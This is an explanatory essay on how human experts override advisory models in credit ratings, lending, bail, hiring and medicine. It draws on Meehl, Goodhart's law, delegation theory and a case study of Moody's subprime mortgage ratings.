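# When experts may override the model: how advisory algorithms lose their hold on credit ratings, loans, bail and medical decisions

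## Advisory models, expert override and Goodhart's law

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely they are to repay investors. Suppose an agency's statistical model calculates that a bond backed by home loans needs 20% credit enhancement for the top grade, AAA. This means that other investors must absorb losses equal to 20% of the loans' total value before this bond's holders lose anything. A committee of analysts reviews the result, discusses the deal and approves AAA with 15%.

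The committee may have had a good reason. Perhaps the lender checks its borrowers' incomes more carefully than most, and the model has no field for that. Or perhaps the bank selling the bond would otherwise have taken its business to another agency. Investors cannot tell which, because either way they see a AAA bond from an agency that has a model.

The model in this example is advisory, meaning that a human decision-maker sees its output but need not follow it. A final decision that departs from the output is an override. Loan officers, bail judges, child protection staff and doctors also work with advisory models, and in all these settings the model can lose influence over decisions while still in use. If experts may override the model whenever they like and have some reason to prefer one answer, its output may hardly limit what they decide, even though having a model still makes the decision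 look like a measurement.

### Why experts have the last word

A formula uses only the data entered into it, and its weights come from past cases that may no longer resemble present ones. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years. He adds that a family doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits to the person in front of them that no statistical evaluation counts. These are respectable reasons for leaving the final decision to a person, but whether that person decides better is an empirical question that researchers have studied for about a century.

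The earliest study concerned parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess drew up 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and previous employment, and gave each Illinois prisoner one point for every favourable factor. He then compared his totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. Burgess expected men with at least ten points to keep their parole, and 86% of them did, compared with 85% and 80% of the men the psychiatrists thought safe. Of the men he expected to violate parole, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists' predictions. His advantage was small, but he made a prediction for every man just by counting factors, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

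Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 comparisons of expert and statistical predictions, roughly all that existed at the time, in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He required that the expert and the formula work from the same information and that the question have a short list of possible answers. Under those conditions the formulas were seldom worse than the experts and often much better. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, use "clinical" broadly for any judgement that people reach by informal reflection, including discussion in a case conference. A rating committee's judgement is clinical in this sense, even if its members consult spreadsheets.

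Dawes, Faust and Meehl brought the finding to a wider scientific audience in 1989, in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*. The paper also covers cases where the expert sees the formula's answer and may depart from it. In one study it describes, clinicians diagnosing brain dysfunction did better with the formula's answer than without it, but worse than the formula alone.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the standard count, analysed 136 studies comparing formulas with experts in predicting human health and behaviour. The formula was substantially more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. A smaller compilation from 2006, which Recht also reports, covered 48 predictions and favoured statistical methods in 52%, clinical judgement in 10% and neither in the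 rest. This record is easy to overstate, since the experts were about as accurate as the formula in nearly half of the 136 studies.

Recht argues that the formulas' success is nearly true by definition. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend. Each forecast's error is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a new offence and 0 for none. Forecasting 30% for every prisoner gives an average error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If an expert instead splits the prisoners by a hunch unrelated to who will reoffend, and forecasts 10% for one half and 50% for the other, the average error rises to 0.25. More generally, if a share *q* of the people with a given file reoffend, the forecast *p* that minimises *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² is *p* = *q*. When forecasts are judged by their average score and the file is the only information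 available, nobody can beat a good estimate of the rate.

### The broken leg

An expert can be right to override the model when they know a fact that is missing from the file. Meehl himself gave the famous example of Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A table of his habits therefore gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But if Glotz has broken his leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the table and put the chance near zero.

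This is the standard argument for allowing exceptions. The broken leg is private information, meaning a relevant fact that the expert knows and the model lacks. It is also rare, anyone can check it, and its effect on cinema-going is not in dispute. None of this is true of a claim like "this lender is more careful than most". Experts who may override the model for broken legs may also override it on hunches, or for reasons they would rather not write down. The right to override improves decisions only if the gains from real broken legs outweigh the harm from the other overrides.

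Meehl proposed checking how often a clinician had been right when he said that a case was different. If his record in those cases was worse than the table's, Meehl thought, we should ignore him. That is good advice where outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. It is harder to follow with bonds, which can take years to fail, and by then the committee has approved many more.

### Goodhart's law

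Bad overrides can come from incentives as well as hunches. Goodhart's law, the usual name for the effect of incentives on measurement, began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation through the money supply, and each tended to target the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he proposed, as a joke, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when pressure is put on it for purposes of control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such regularities can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when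 the data were collected.

Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on audits of British universities. Davies, in *Goodhart as Epistemologist*, complains that this slogan loses the point. A thermostat targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of how warm the room is. Goodhart's central bankers got into trouble because they targeted a stand-in for what they cared about. Credit ratings can run into the same problem, since investors care about losses and a rating is a stand-in for those.

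Several different things can go wrong with a stand-in. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also means choosing its errors. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone, to take an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), ends up with a team that is less good than it is tall.
- Extremal: the relationship between measure and goal fails at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its readings understate the damage to expect from a storm.
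- Causal: intervening on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who raises her pupils' grades has not taught them anything.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, exploit the measure. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

The regressional variant is unavoidable but often mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure *M* as the goal *G* plus an error. The effect is weak if the errors are normally distributed. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous values of *G*. *M* and *G* are then negatively correlated among the top values of *M*, so pushing for a still higher score makes the result worse.

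Approving AAA at 15% most resembles the teacher changing the grades, because the bond gets its AAA while the loans stay as they were. Manheim and Garrabrant class the grade-changing as causal if the teacher is the one whose goal the grades serve, and as a different case if she is an agent with goals of her own. A rating committee could be in either position. But if the committee is right about the loans, neither case applies, so an override alone doesn't show that one of them has occurred. Goodhart gives a warning in *Goodhart's law* that fits committees well. Authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore others' manipulation of the result.

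### How a pool of loans becomes a AAA bond

All parties in the rating business have a lot to gain. Suppose a bank places $100 million of mortgages in a separate legal entity, which sells bonds and pays the bondholders out of the borrowers' monthly payments. The bonds are divided into tranches, which absorb losses in a set order. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis in the United States, describes a typical division. For this pool, it would give $80 million of AAA bonds, $15 million rated AA or A, $3 million rated BBB, and a bottom $2 million of BB bonds and a usually unrated equity tranche.

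Borrowers' payments go to the AAA holders first, while losses fall on the lowest slice first. If the pool loses $12 million, the bottom two slices are wiped out, the AA and A holders lose $7 million of their $15 million, and the AAA holders lose nothing. The $20 million of other people's money that absorbs losses before the AAA holders' money does is the 20% credit enhancement.

Pooling helps only to the extent that loans fail independently. In the commission's illustration, two $1 bonds each have a one-half chance of default, and a senior tranche gets the first dollar that comes in. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails only when both bonds do, a chance of one in four. If the bonds always fail together, its chance of failure is one half, the same as for either bond alone.

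With enhancement of 15%, the seller of the $100 million pool can offer $85 million of AAA bonds instead of $80 million. The seller benefits because AAA bonds pay the lowest interest. Buyers also had reason to want the high rating itself, because a 2001 rule required American banks to hold five times as much capital against a BBB security as against one rated AAA or AA.

Until the 1970s, investors bought the agencies' research by subscription. Since then, the issuer of a bond has chosen the agency and paid its fee. This allows what *The Credit Rating Crisis* describes as rating shopping, in which an issuer picks the agency with the highest rating or the laxest criteria. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to base capital requirements for securities dealers on ratings. It feared that the dealers' demand for high grades would inflate ratings, so it recognised only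 those of approved agencies.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how Moody's, one of the three large agencies, rated pools of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) from about 1996 to 2006. Analysts began with details of the loans, such as the size of each loan relative to the value of the house, the borrower's credit score and the proof of income. They used statistical relationships to estimate the pool's expected loss from these details. In one hypothetical pool, raising the average loan by ten percentage points of house value raised the expected loss from 0.82% to 1.39%. Moody's then multiplied the estimate by a factor for the lender, below one for lenders it considered good and above one for those it considered poor. It also estimated how far losses might differ from the expected figure, and fitted a curve that gave a probability for every size of loss.

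Moody's could use this curve to work out the expected loss on any tranche. For each possible pool loss, it took the part that exceeded the tranche's cushion, multiplied it by the probability of that loss, and added up the results. Its benchmark for Aaa, its top grade, was an expected loss of less than 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond.

That standard is severe, so five percentage points of enhancement can matter a lot. For the $85 million tranche, the limit on expected loss is $1,360. Suppose the only real danger is that the pool loses $18 million, which would cost this tranche $3 million. The tranche then meets the Aaa standard only if the chance of such a loss within five years is below about 1 in 2,200. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $30,000, about 22 times the limit. With 20% enhancement, the same $18 million loss would not reach the top tranche.

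These calculations did not settle the rating. After lawyers had checked the documents, the lead analyst presented the deal to a rating committee of other analysts and managers, which deliberated, sometimes made adjustments, and voted. The SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) found that the large agencies had not always documented why they departed from their models.

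### Following the model too much, or too little

When a decision of this kind turns out badly, critics make two complaints that are easily confused. One is that the experts trusted the model too much and accepted its output without thinking, even when their own evidence contradicted it. This is known as automation bias. Recht worries about a slower version, in which practitioners defer to their apps for so long that they lose their own expertise. The other complaint is that the experts trusted the model too little and overrode it for reasons unrelated to the case.

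A bad rating can result from relying too much on a model, from overriding it, or from a combination of model error and override. Suppose that house prices are about to fall and a bond needs 30% credit enhancement, but the model, whose data come from years of rising prices, gives 20%. A committee that approves 20% has relied too much on a bad model. If it approves 15% instead, the bond is 15 points short, ten because of the model's error and five because of the committee's override. Anyone who blames the whole shortfall on too much trust in models will recommend more room for human judgement, even though human judgement caused five points of it.

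A single deal also doesn't show how much the model influences the committee's decision. That requires comparing decisions on deals for which the model's output differs. Suppose the model's result is 20% for one pool and 24% for a riskier one. If the committee approves 15% for the first and 19% for the second, its decision moves one point for every point the model's result moves. Pass-through is then 1, and riskier pools still need thicker cushions, even though every deal gets a five-point discount. If the committee approves 15% for both, pass-through is 0. The analysts still run the model and present its result at every meeting, but the committee's vote would be the same without it.

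## When a right to override helps and when it cancels the model

A committee that votes the same way whatever the model's result is not necessarily wrong, since it may know things about the loans that make the result irrelevant. Suppose that the right credit enhancement for a pool is the model's result plus a correction, which reflects private information such as how carefully the lender checked its borrowers' incomes. The correction averages zero over many pools and has variance *v*. Anyone who simply adopts the model's result misses the correction every time, so the mean squared error is *v*. The expert sees the correction, but with random noise of variance *n*, and then shifts the decision by a bias *b* in the direction they prefer. Their errors consist of the noise and the bias, and the mean square of these is *n* + *b*². The right to override therefore improves decisions only if

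*v* > *n* + *b*².

If the correction has a standard deviation of three percentage points and the noise has a standard deviation of two, then *v* is 9 and *n* is 4. This expert can lean by up to about 2.2 points before the right to override does more harm than good. A better model has a smaller *v*, so an expert who should have been allowed to override an old model perhaps should not be allowed to override its replacement.

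The condition assumes that experts take their own readings at face value. A more modest expert would multiply each reading by *v*/(*v* + *n*), which reduces the error due to noise to *vn*/(*v* + *n*), always less than *v*. If the noise is as large as the correction, an unbiased expert who acts on the full reading gains nothing over the model, while one who acts on half of it halves the error. Overconfidence can therefore cancel the benefit of an override even when nobody has a stake in the answer. This may explain why the clinicians diagnosing brain dysfunction did worse when given the formula than the formula did alone.

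### Limits on adjustments

Allowing overrides only up to a limit can produce less error than allowing them freely or banning them. Suppose half of all pools are good and deserve two points less enhancement than the model gives, the other half are bad and deserve two points more, and the committee can tell without error which is which. The model alone is always two points out, a squared error of 4. Suppose also that the committee leans towards low enhancement by 1.5 points, perhaps to please the banks that pay it. If it can override freely, it takes 3.5 points off the requirement for good pools and adds only half a point for bad ones. Every decision is then 1.5 points too low, and the mean squared error is 2.25. With a limit of two points either way, the committee takes off the correct two points for good pools and still adds half a point for bad ones, so the mean squared error falls to 1.125.

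With a bias of 3, a committee free to override the model without limit takes five points off for the good pools and one point off for the bad ones, which needed two points added. Its error is 9. The two-point limit halves the error to 4.5, but the model alone still does better, with an error of 4.

A limit of two points is not the best possible rule, so this committee should not necessarily lose its say. Suppose instead that it must either subtract exactly two points or add exactly two, and cannot leave the result unchanged. With a bias of 1.5, it would like to add half a point for a bad pool. Adding two is closer to that than subtracting two, so it adds two and gets every pool right. With a bias of 3, the best pair of options is to subtract three points or add one. For a bad pool, the committee wants to subtract one point, which is equally far from both options. If it settles ties in the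 investors' favour, every decision is one point out.

| Rule | Mean squared error, bias 1.5 | Mean squared error, bias 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4 | 4 |
| Free override | 2.25 | 9 |
| Adjustments of up to two points | 1.125 | 4.5 |
| Best pair of permitted adjustments | 0 | 1 |

Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, prove that gaps of this kind are a general feature of the best rule when only a few situations are possible. They compare this rule with the instructions judges give to juries. Jurors who are unsure about a murder charge may want to compromise on manslaughter, and to prevent this the judge tells them to convict of manslaughter only if they agree that the defendant committed it. But whoever writes such a rule must know how large the bias and the corrections are.

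Economists call this the delegation problem. In the version that Bengt Holmström developed in the 1970s and 1980s, a principal (here the agency's management, or a regulator) lacks the expert's knowledge and cannot pay for good decisions, but can fix in advance which decisions the expert may choose from. In the textbook case, the right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the expert always wants a decision that is higher by *b*. The solution, which *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates, is to cap the expert's choice at 1 − *b*, which gives a mean squared error of *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. Once *b* reaches one half, the principal should ignore the expert and choose 0.5.

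With a bias of 0.3, free choice gives an error of 0.09, and always choosing 0.5 gives 0.083, so under the simple condition this expert would get no say. But a cap at 0.7 reduces the error to 0.054. The expert still chooses freely when the right answer is below 0.4. Above that, the cap holds the decision at 0.7, which is the average right answer in those cases. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extends the theory to more general preferences and shows that a single unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

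All this assumes that the principal knows how often each kind of case comes up. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and judges each rule by its worst case. The best fixed rule is then to give the expert full discretion for biases up to one half and none above that, because any rule that responds to the expert's knowledge lets the whole bias through in at least one case. Random limits do better. With a bias of one half, a principal could set the decision at 0.25 with probability one third and otherwise let the expert choose anything from 0.5 to 1, which cuts the worst expected error from 0.25 to 0.1875. The best rule overall has a default decision, a forbidden zone just above it, and beyond that zone a range of discretion with randomly drawn ends.

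It is hard to imagine a rating agency setting its limits at random. The forbidden zone is easier to defend, because a biased expert with no information to add would ask for a small step from the default in the direction of the bias.

A principal can also limit how many overrides an expert makes. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models someone with a fixed number of overrides for a series of cases and finds that the best strategy is to save them for outliers. This suits rare exceptions such as Meehl's broken leg. But a biased expert will most value an override when private information and bias point the same way. In the rating example, the expert would use every override to lower requirements.

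Many overrides concern yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, considers a social worker who investigates too few reports because they find investigations burdensome. Suppose the agency wants an investigation whenever the chance of harm exceeds 30%, the worker investigates only above 50%, and a public risk score puts a case at 40%. If the worker's private knowledge would move that estimate to either 20% or 60%, the worker and the agency agree on what to do in both events, so the worker should decide. If it would move the estimate only to 35% or 45%, the worker never investigates and the agency always would, so the worker's decision is worse than acting on the score. The worker's discretion therefore helps only when private knowledge is strong enough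 to move the estimate out of the range where the two disagree. Xu finds more generally that requiring a human in the loop can do this kind of harm.

### What pass-through can reveal

Choosing among these rules is pointless if nobody can tell whether the model constrains the experts. The obvious measure is pass-through, the average change in the final decision when the model's result rises by one point. If the decision is the model's result *M* plus an adjustment *A*, and *A* changes by *k* on average when *M* rises by one point, the pass-through is 1 + *k*.

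Now suppose the committee has a fixed target *T*, say the 15% that the bank has asked for. Its adjustment is then always *T* − *M*, so model results of 20%, 24% and 28% lead to adjustments of −5, −9 and −13 points. The adjustment cancels each extra point in the result, so *k* is −1 and pass-through is zero. An outsider could easily mistake this for careful work, because every file contains a model result and an adjustment with reasons. A limit on adjustments would restore part of the model's influence. If the committee may move the result by at most three points, results of 20% and 24% lead to decisions of 17% and 21%, and above 18% each extra point in the result adds a point to the decision.

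But low pass-through alone does not prove that experts are misusing their right to override, because well-informed experts also undo the output of a poor model. Suppose the true requirements of different pools have a variance of 4, and the model's result equals the true requirement plus an unrelated error with a variance of 12. On average, only a quarter of each extra point in the result reflects a real difference between pools, so an expert who always finds the true requirement will show a pass-through of 0.25. High pass-through does not prove honesty either, because the committee that takes five points off every deal has a pass-through of 1.

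Checking whether an expert's adjustments predict outcomes helps show whether the expert is informed or working toward a target. If a rating committee knows something the model doesn't, then among pools for which the model gave the same result, those whose requirement the committee lowered should lose less than the others. If they lose just as much, the committee either knew nothing more than the model or ignored what it knew. A committee that passes this test may still be too generous on average, so the overall level of losses needs checking too. Researchers have been able to measure the adjustments themselves for collateralized debt obligations, which are bonds backed by pools of other debt securities.

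Hiring is a good example of the test. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs an online assessment, which rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. Introducing the assessment lengthened the average worker's stay by about a quarter, in jobs that half the workers left within about three months. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager passed over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one. They divided each manager's count by the largest number possible with those applicants, and the resulting rate averaged 22%.

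This rate alone doesn't show whether exceptions help, because both good private information and bias make them more frequent. If information were the main cause, managers with many exceptions should have made better hires, but their workers left sooner than those of other managers at the same location with similar applicants. Where the firms recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these managers had given up longer stays to get more productive workers. The data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who overruled the test. The researchers tried to allow for such refusals but could not observe them.

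Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, got the opposite answer in an emergency department, and their result shows the risk of judging experts by accuracy alone. They studied 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, for which a standard score adds up points for characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors hospitalised 86% of the patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time and still caught 97% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%.

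The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine of the score's inputs and tested whether swapping the doctors' two decisions would make them better or worse. If the doctors had no further information, a swap should help as often as it hurts. Among 1,000 pairs, it would have made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2. The doctors evidently knew something that the score leaves out, perhaps including whether a patient takes blood thinners. They also seem to have given safety much more weight than freeing beds, a preference that counts as error when decisions are scored only as right or wrong. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not allow for decisions that themselves change the outcome.

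Doctors' judgement can be used without giving them the last word. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a follow-up, treats the expert's judgement as one more input. Within each group of cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart, it fits a line that predicts outcomes from expert forecasts. In the terms used above, the line's intercept removes a constant bias and its slope reduces the effect of noise, leaving an error of *vn*/(*v* + *n*), which is lower than the model's alone. Even a heavily biased expert's forecasts are therefore useful if someone else makes the final calculation. This works only while experts keep forecasting as before, and they may not once they learn that the calculation corrects for their bias.

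### Four places where the constraint can fail

The committee that sees the model's figure of 20% and approves 15% gets around the model by changing its output. This is easier to detect than any other way of getting around the model, provided that someone records both numbers.

An expert can also influence the model's result by changing the inputs. If an analyst records the borrowers' incomes as better documented than they are, the model may return 15%, and the committee can approve that figure without an override. Bank loan officers do something similar when they score the same applicant repeatedly with different entries. Anyone who measured pass-through from the recorded result to the decision would get 1.

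A third way to get around the model is to change its settings. Lowering Moody's factor for the lender from 1 to 0.8, for instance, would cut the expected loss from 1.39% to 1.11%. Assumptions about how likely loans are to fail together matter even more for the senior tranche. In the earlier illustration with two bonds, changing this assumption alone could halve the senior tranche's chance of failure, and investors cannot directly observe which assumption is right.

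Finally, those the model is meant to constrain may choose or redesign it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, treat this as a delegation problem in which the expert picks a whole prediction formula. For example, a lender might build a risk model that underpredicts defaults so that it can borrow more against its loans. The overseer may be unable to follow a formula with hundreds of variables and so have to rely on a simple summary.

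To see which summaries help, the researchers built credit scores from more than 500 variables on over 200,000 borrowers. An unregulated lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Regulation based on a summary of the score's average behaviour cut the gap to 0.9 points, and a summary aimed at differences between groups cut it almost to zero. Requiring the lender to use a simple, fully transparent formula narrowed the gap by only one point and made the predictions considerably worse. An overseer who knows the direction of the builder's bias does better to check for that bias than to require a fully transparent model.

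Limiting overrides made after the model produces its output leaves the other three routes open to experts, and may push them towards those routes. A lenient setting or redesign affects every later deal, whereas an override affects only one.

### Goodhart's law or conflict of interest

When a committee overrides the model's 20% and approves 15%, the model's result is still as informative as before, so Goodhart's law does not apply to it. If the committee ignored the result to keep a client, that is a conflict of interest. But the same override can also be an instance of Goodhart's law for investors, who rely on the AAA grade because they have learned from past bonds how rarely AAA fails. Such votes can make that record a poor guide to new bonds.

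Goodhart's law applies most clearly to altered inputs, because well-documented income stops predicting repayment once analysts tick the "well-documented" box to get a result. It also applies to settings when analysts tune them deal by deal until the model gives the target result. Whether it applies to redesign depends on the motive and the method. Deliberately building a lenient model is a conflict of interest, which can do damage even if no statistical relationship breaks down. But an agency that runs three equally good models and uses the lowest result has a regressional Goodhart problem, even if it is honest about each model. If the models' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of two points, the lowest result will be about 1.7 points too low on average.

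The distinction matters because re-estimating a model can repair some Goodhart effects but does nothing about a committee that ignores the output. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, work out how much re-estimation can achieve. In their model, a borrower's chance of repaying depends on a score α + β*x*, where *x* is a true characteristic of the borrower. A lender estimates α and β from past borrowers who had no reason to cheat, then announces the formula. New borrowers can then report a higher *x* at a cost.

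If *x* never predicted repayment (β is zero), nothing changes. If it did, re-estimating the formula on the new borrowers must lower the intercept, the slope, or both. This is a qualified form of Goodhart's collapse, because the inflated variable keeps some predictive value. Any formula that stays stable after re-estimation must still give *x* some weight, because with zero weight nobody would have a reason to inflate it, and honest reports of *x* would predict repayment again.

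The lender's predictions lose accuracy when some borrowers inflate their scores more than others. If all borrowers add the same amount δ, the lender can lower the intercept α by βδ, where β is the slope, and get the same prediction as from the true score *x*, since α − βδ + β(*x* + δ) = α + β*x*. With an intercept of 0.5, a slope of 0.25 and inflation of 0.2, the corrected intercept is 0.45. Gamba and Hennesy find cases in which the lender should announce a steeper slope than the true one, so that every borrower cheats and the correction works for all. But in the standard versions of their model, weaker borrowers have more reason to inflate their scores, because a given improvement saves them more interest.

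They write about borrowers who cheat, but the same arithmetic applies to rating committees. If a committee subtracts five points from the model's figure for every deal, anyone who knows this can add them back. If it instead aims for 15% on every pool, it subtracts more from the riskier ones. Once every pool has 15%, no correction to that figure can separate the safe pools from the dangerous ones.

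## Moody's mortgage ratings, 2000 to 2007

For most of the subprime boom, Moody's had no model result for its committees to override. Until December 2006, its analysts rated a subprime pool by comparing it with subprime pools the agency had already rated, a practice known as benchmarking, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a US Senate subcommittee that had obtained Moody's internal emails. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff described a calculation of expected losses based on Moody's public documents, but analysts seem to have relied on it much less than those documents suggest.

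*Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, by Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, reconstructs the history from both inquiries. Its sources include interviews with 19 current and former Moody's employees and more than 600 pages of memos and emails. The interviews it quotes date from 2010, when everyone knew how the ratings had turned out, so the emails are better evidence of what people believed at the time.

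### From the 1996 formula to M3 Subprime

Moody's introduced its published calculation in 1996. It used loan records from 1987 to 1992 and other figures from the mortgage industry. Analysts compared the result for each new mortgage pool with the record of earlier pools.

In 2000 Moody's began work on a more elaborate model, Moody's Mortgage Metrics, or M3. It introduced M3 in 2003 for jumbo loans, which are too large for the government-backed mortgage companies to buy, and for Alt-A loans, whose borrowers have fairly good credit but often incomplete paperwork. Moody's estimated how defaults depend on the borrower, the house and the economy, using the histories of over 500,000 jumbo loans to borrowers with good credit. To rate a new pool, an analyst loaded the issuer's spreadsheet of loans. The program ran each loan through 1,250 simulated economies, each with its own path for interest rates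 and for each state's unemployment and house prices. Each simulated quarter depended on the quarters before it, and the first ones depended on the latest real figures, so a simulation run during a boom started with rising house prices.

The model gave the analyst an expected loss for the pool and the credit enhancement needed for a Aaa rating. The required enhancement depended almost entirely on the worst few of the 1,250 simulated economies. If all 1,250 count equally, a tranche that loses 2% of its value in one economy and nothing in the others has an expected loss of 0.0016%, which is Moody's limit for Aaa.

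M3 Subprime followed in late 2006. Moody's built it on about two million subprime loans from a ten-year period, but kept the simulated economies from M3. Roger Stein, one of the developers, explained to investigators that unemployment in Texas is the same for every kind of mortgage. Where data were missing, the team relied on analysts' judgement, for example about how many borrowers would repay early by refinancing. A borrower who refinances leaves the pool and can no longer default in it. If each year 40% of borrowers refinance and 5% of the rest default, about 6% of the original loans will have defaulted after three years. If only 10% refinance each year, about 12% will have defaulted.

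Stein said that if the analysts' chosen value for such a setting didn't produce high enough losses, the team adjusted other settings. These changes made the model stricter but less independent of the people it was supposed to inform. In a November 2007 email, published in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing exhibits *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), Stein wrote that each ad hoc rule took the team further from the data and closer to models that "ape" analysts' expectations. If developers tune a model until it gives the losses analysts expect, its agreement with them is no evidence that they are right. A committee could then follow the model exactly, with a pass-through of 1, without learning anything from it.

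This diagnosis came in November 2007, four months after the first mass downgrades. Stein had already warned in January 2006 that failing to recalibrate the prime model and fix the simulation would create a growing number of inconsistencies.

### Rating by comparison

In 2003 Moody's wrote that it had delegated "the bulk of the determination" of credit enhancement to M3, at least for large, geographically diverse pools from established lenders. Omidvar and colleagues found that rating committees treated the output as much less final. The committees used M3 and M3 Subprime together with the 1996 model, earlier deals and their own opinion of the lender.

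To benchmark a pool, the lead analyst gathered tables of the loans in earlier pools and wrote a memo recommending a rating. David Teicher, one of the Moody's employees interviewed, said the approach worked for so long because a given lender's pools tended to be very similar. The shortcut is reasonable as long as the pools remain similar, but the tables summarised each characteristic separately, so they could not show which weaknesses occurred together in the same loan.

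Suppose that in each of two pools, half the loans are for nearly the full value of the house and half, possibly including some of the same loans, go to borrowers with low credit scores. A loan with neither weakness has a 2% chance of default, and each weakness quadruples that chance. In the first pool, every loan has exactly one weakness, so 8% of the loans default. In the second, half the loans have both weaknesses and default at a rate of 32%, while the other half have neither and default at a rate of 2%, so 17% default overall. The two pools have identical summary tables. Teicher said that Moody's had not expected issuers to play around much with such combinations.

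Benchmarking also makes one committee's concession the next committee's starting point. If each committee approves a quarter of a point less than the last similar deal had, the requirement falls by five points over twenty deals without anyone making a large exception. Two Moody's emails from April 2006, among the exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, show how awkward it was to break with earlier decisions. One employee was comfortable keeping the levels a committee had already set, since a large adjustment "would be hard to explain to Bear", presumably the investment bank Bear Stearns. Another, facing resistance from Goldman Sachs, saw no way round the problem "without telling them we were wrong in the past".

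Moody's rating committees still lacked a single standard after M3 Subprime was introduced. In June 2007 a Moody's analyst complained by email that committee chairs had given different guidelines on how much surplus enhancement a bond needed before it could move up to Aaa. The figures ranged from 10% to one third of the bond's size, or from $3 million to $10 million for a $30 million bond. A bond with the same model result could therefore get Aaa from one chair and a lower rating from another. The analyst asked for general guidance so that colleagues would not have to check each case with a manager.

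### Why frequent revisions were not enough

Moody's revised its models repeatedly and still missed what was happening to mortgages. Omidvar and colleagues call this dynamic inertia and explain it by four mechanisms:

- Small revisions of an old theory ("bounded retheorization"). For M3 Subprime, Moody's derived its curve of expected losses over time from the past performance of prime loans, instead of asking whether subprime loans fail in a different way.
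- Unchanged assumptions about data ("sedimentation of assumptions"). Before 2000, more than 98% of mortgages came with extensive documents, but by the years before the crisis 27% required few or none. Until 2007, according to Teicher, Moody's still believed the information it got from issuers and thought it unnecessary to see the results of their checks on the loans.
- Reliance on simulated futures ("simulation of the unknown future"). Past declines in house prices had been confined to individual states, so the 1,250 economies gave little weight to a large fall across the whole country.
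- Divided responsibility ("specialized compartmentalization"). Mathematicians built the simulation, analysts chose many of the settings, and committees decided what to do with the result. Nobody was in charge of the whole, which helps explain how chairs could give such different guidance on enhancement.

The third mechanism is the easiest to check. Moody's updated its simulations each quarter with data from its sister company, Economy.com. In October 2006 Economy.com's chief economist, Mark Zandi, published a forecast that national house prices would probably fall in 2007, for the first time since the Great Depression. He predicted double-digit falls in nearly 20 metropolitan areas and smaller ones in many others, a much milder decline than the one that followed. The chief economist of the company that supplied the simulation's data was therefore predicting a national fall in prices that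 the rating side hardly allowed for.

It is harder to say how much the four mechanisms explain, because the researchers studied only one firm, which they chose for having failed. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's main rival, is a useful comparison. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006. S&P bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002 and another 2.9 million in 2005, and its ratings failed too, so the lack of new data may not be a large part of the explanation.

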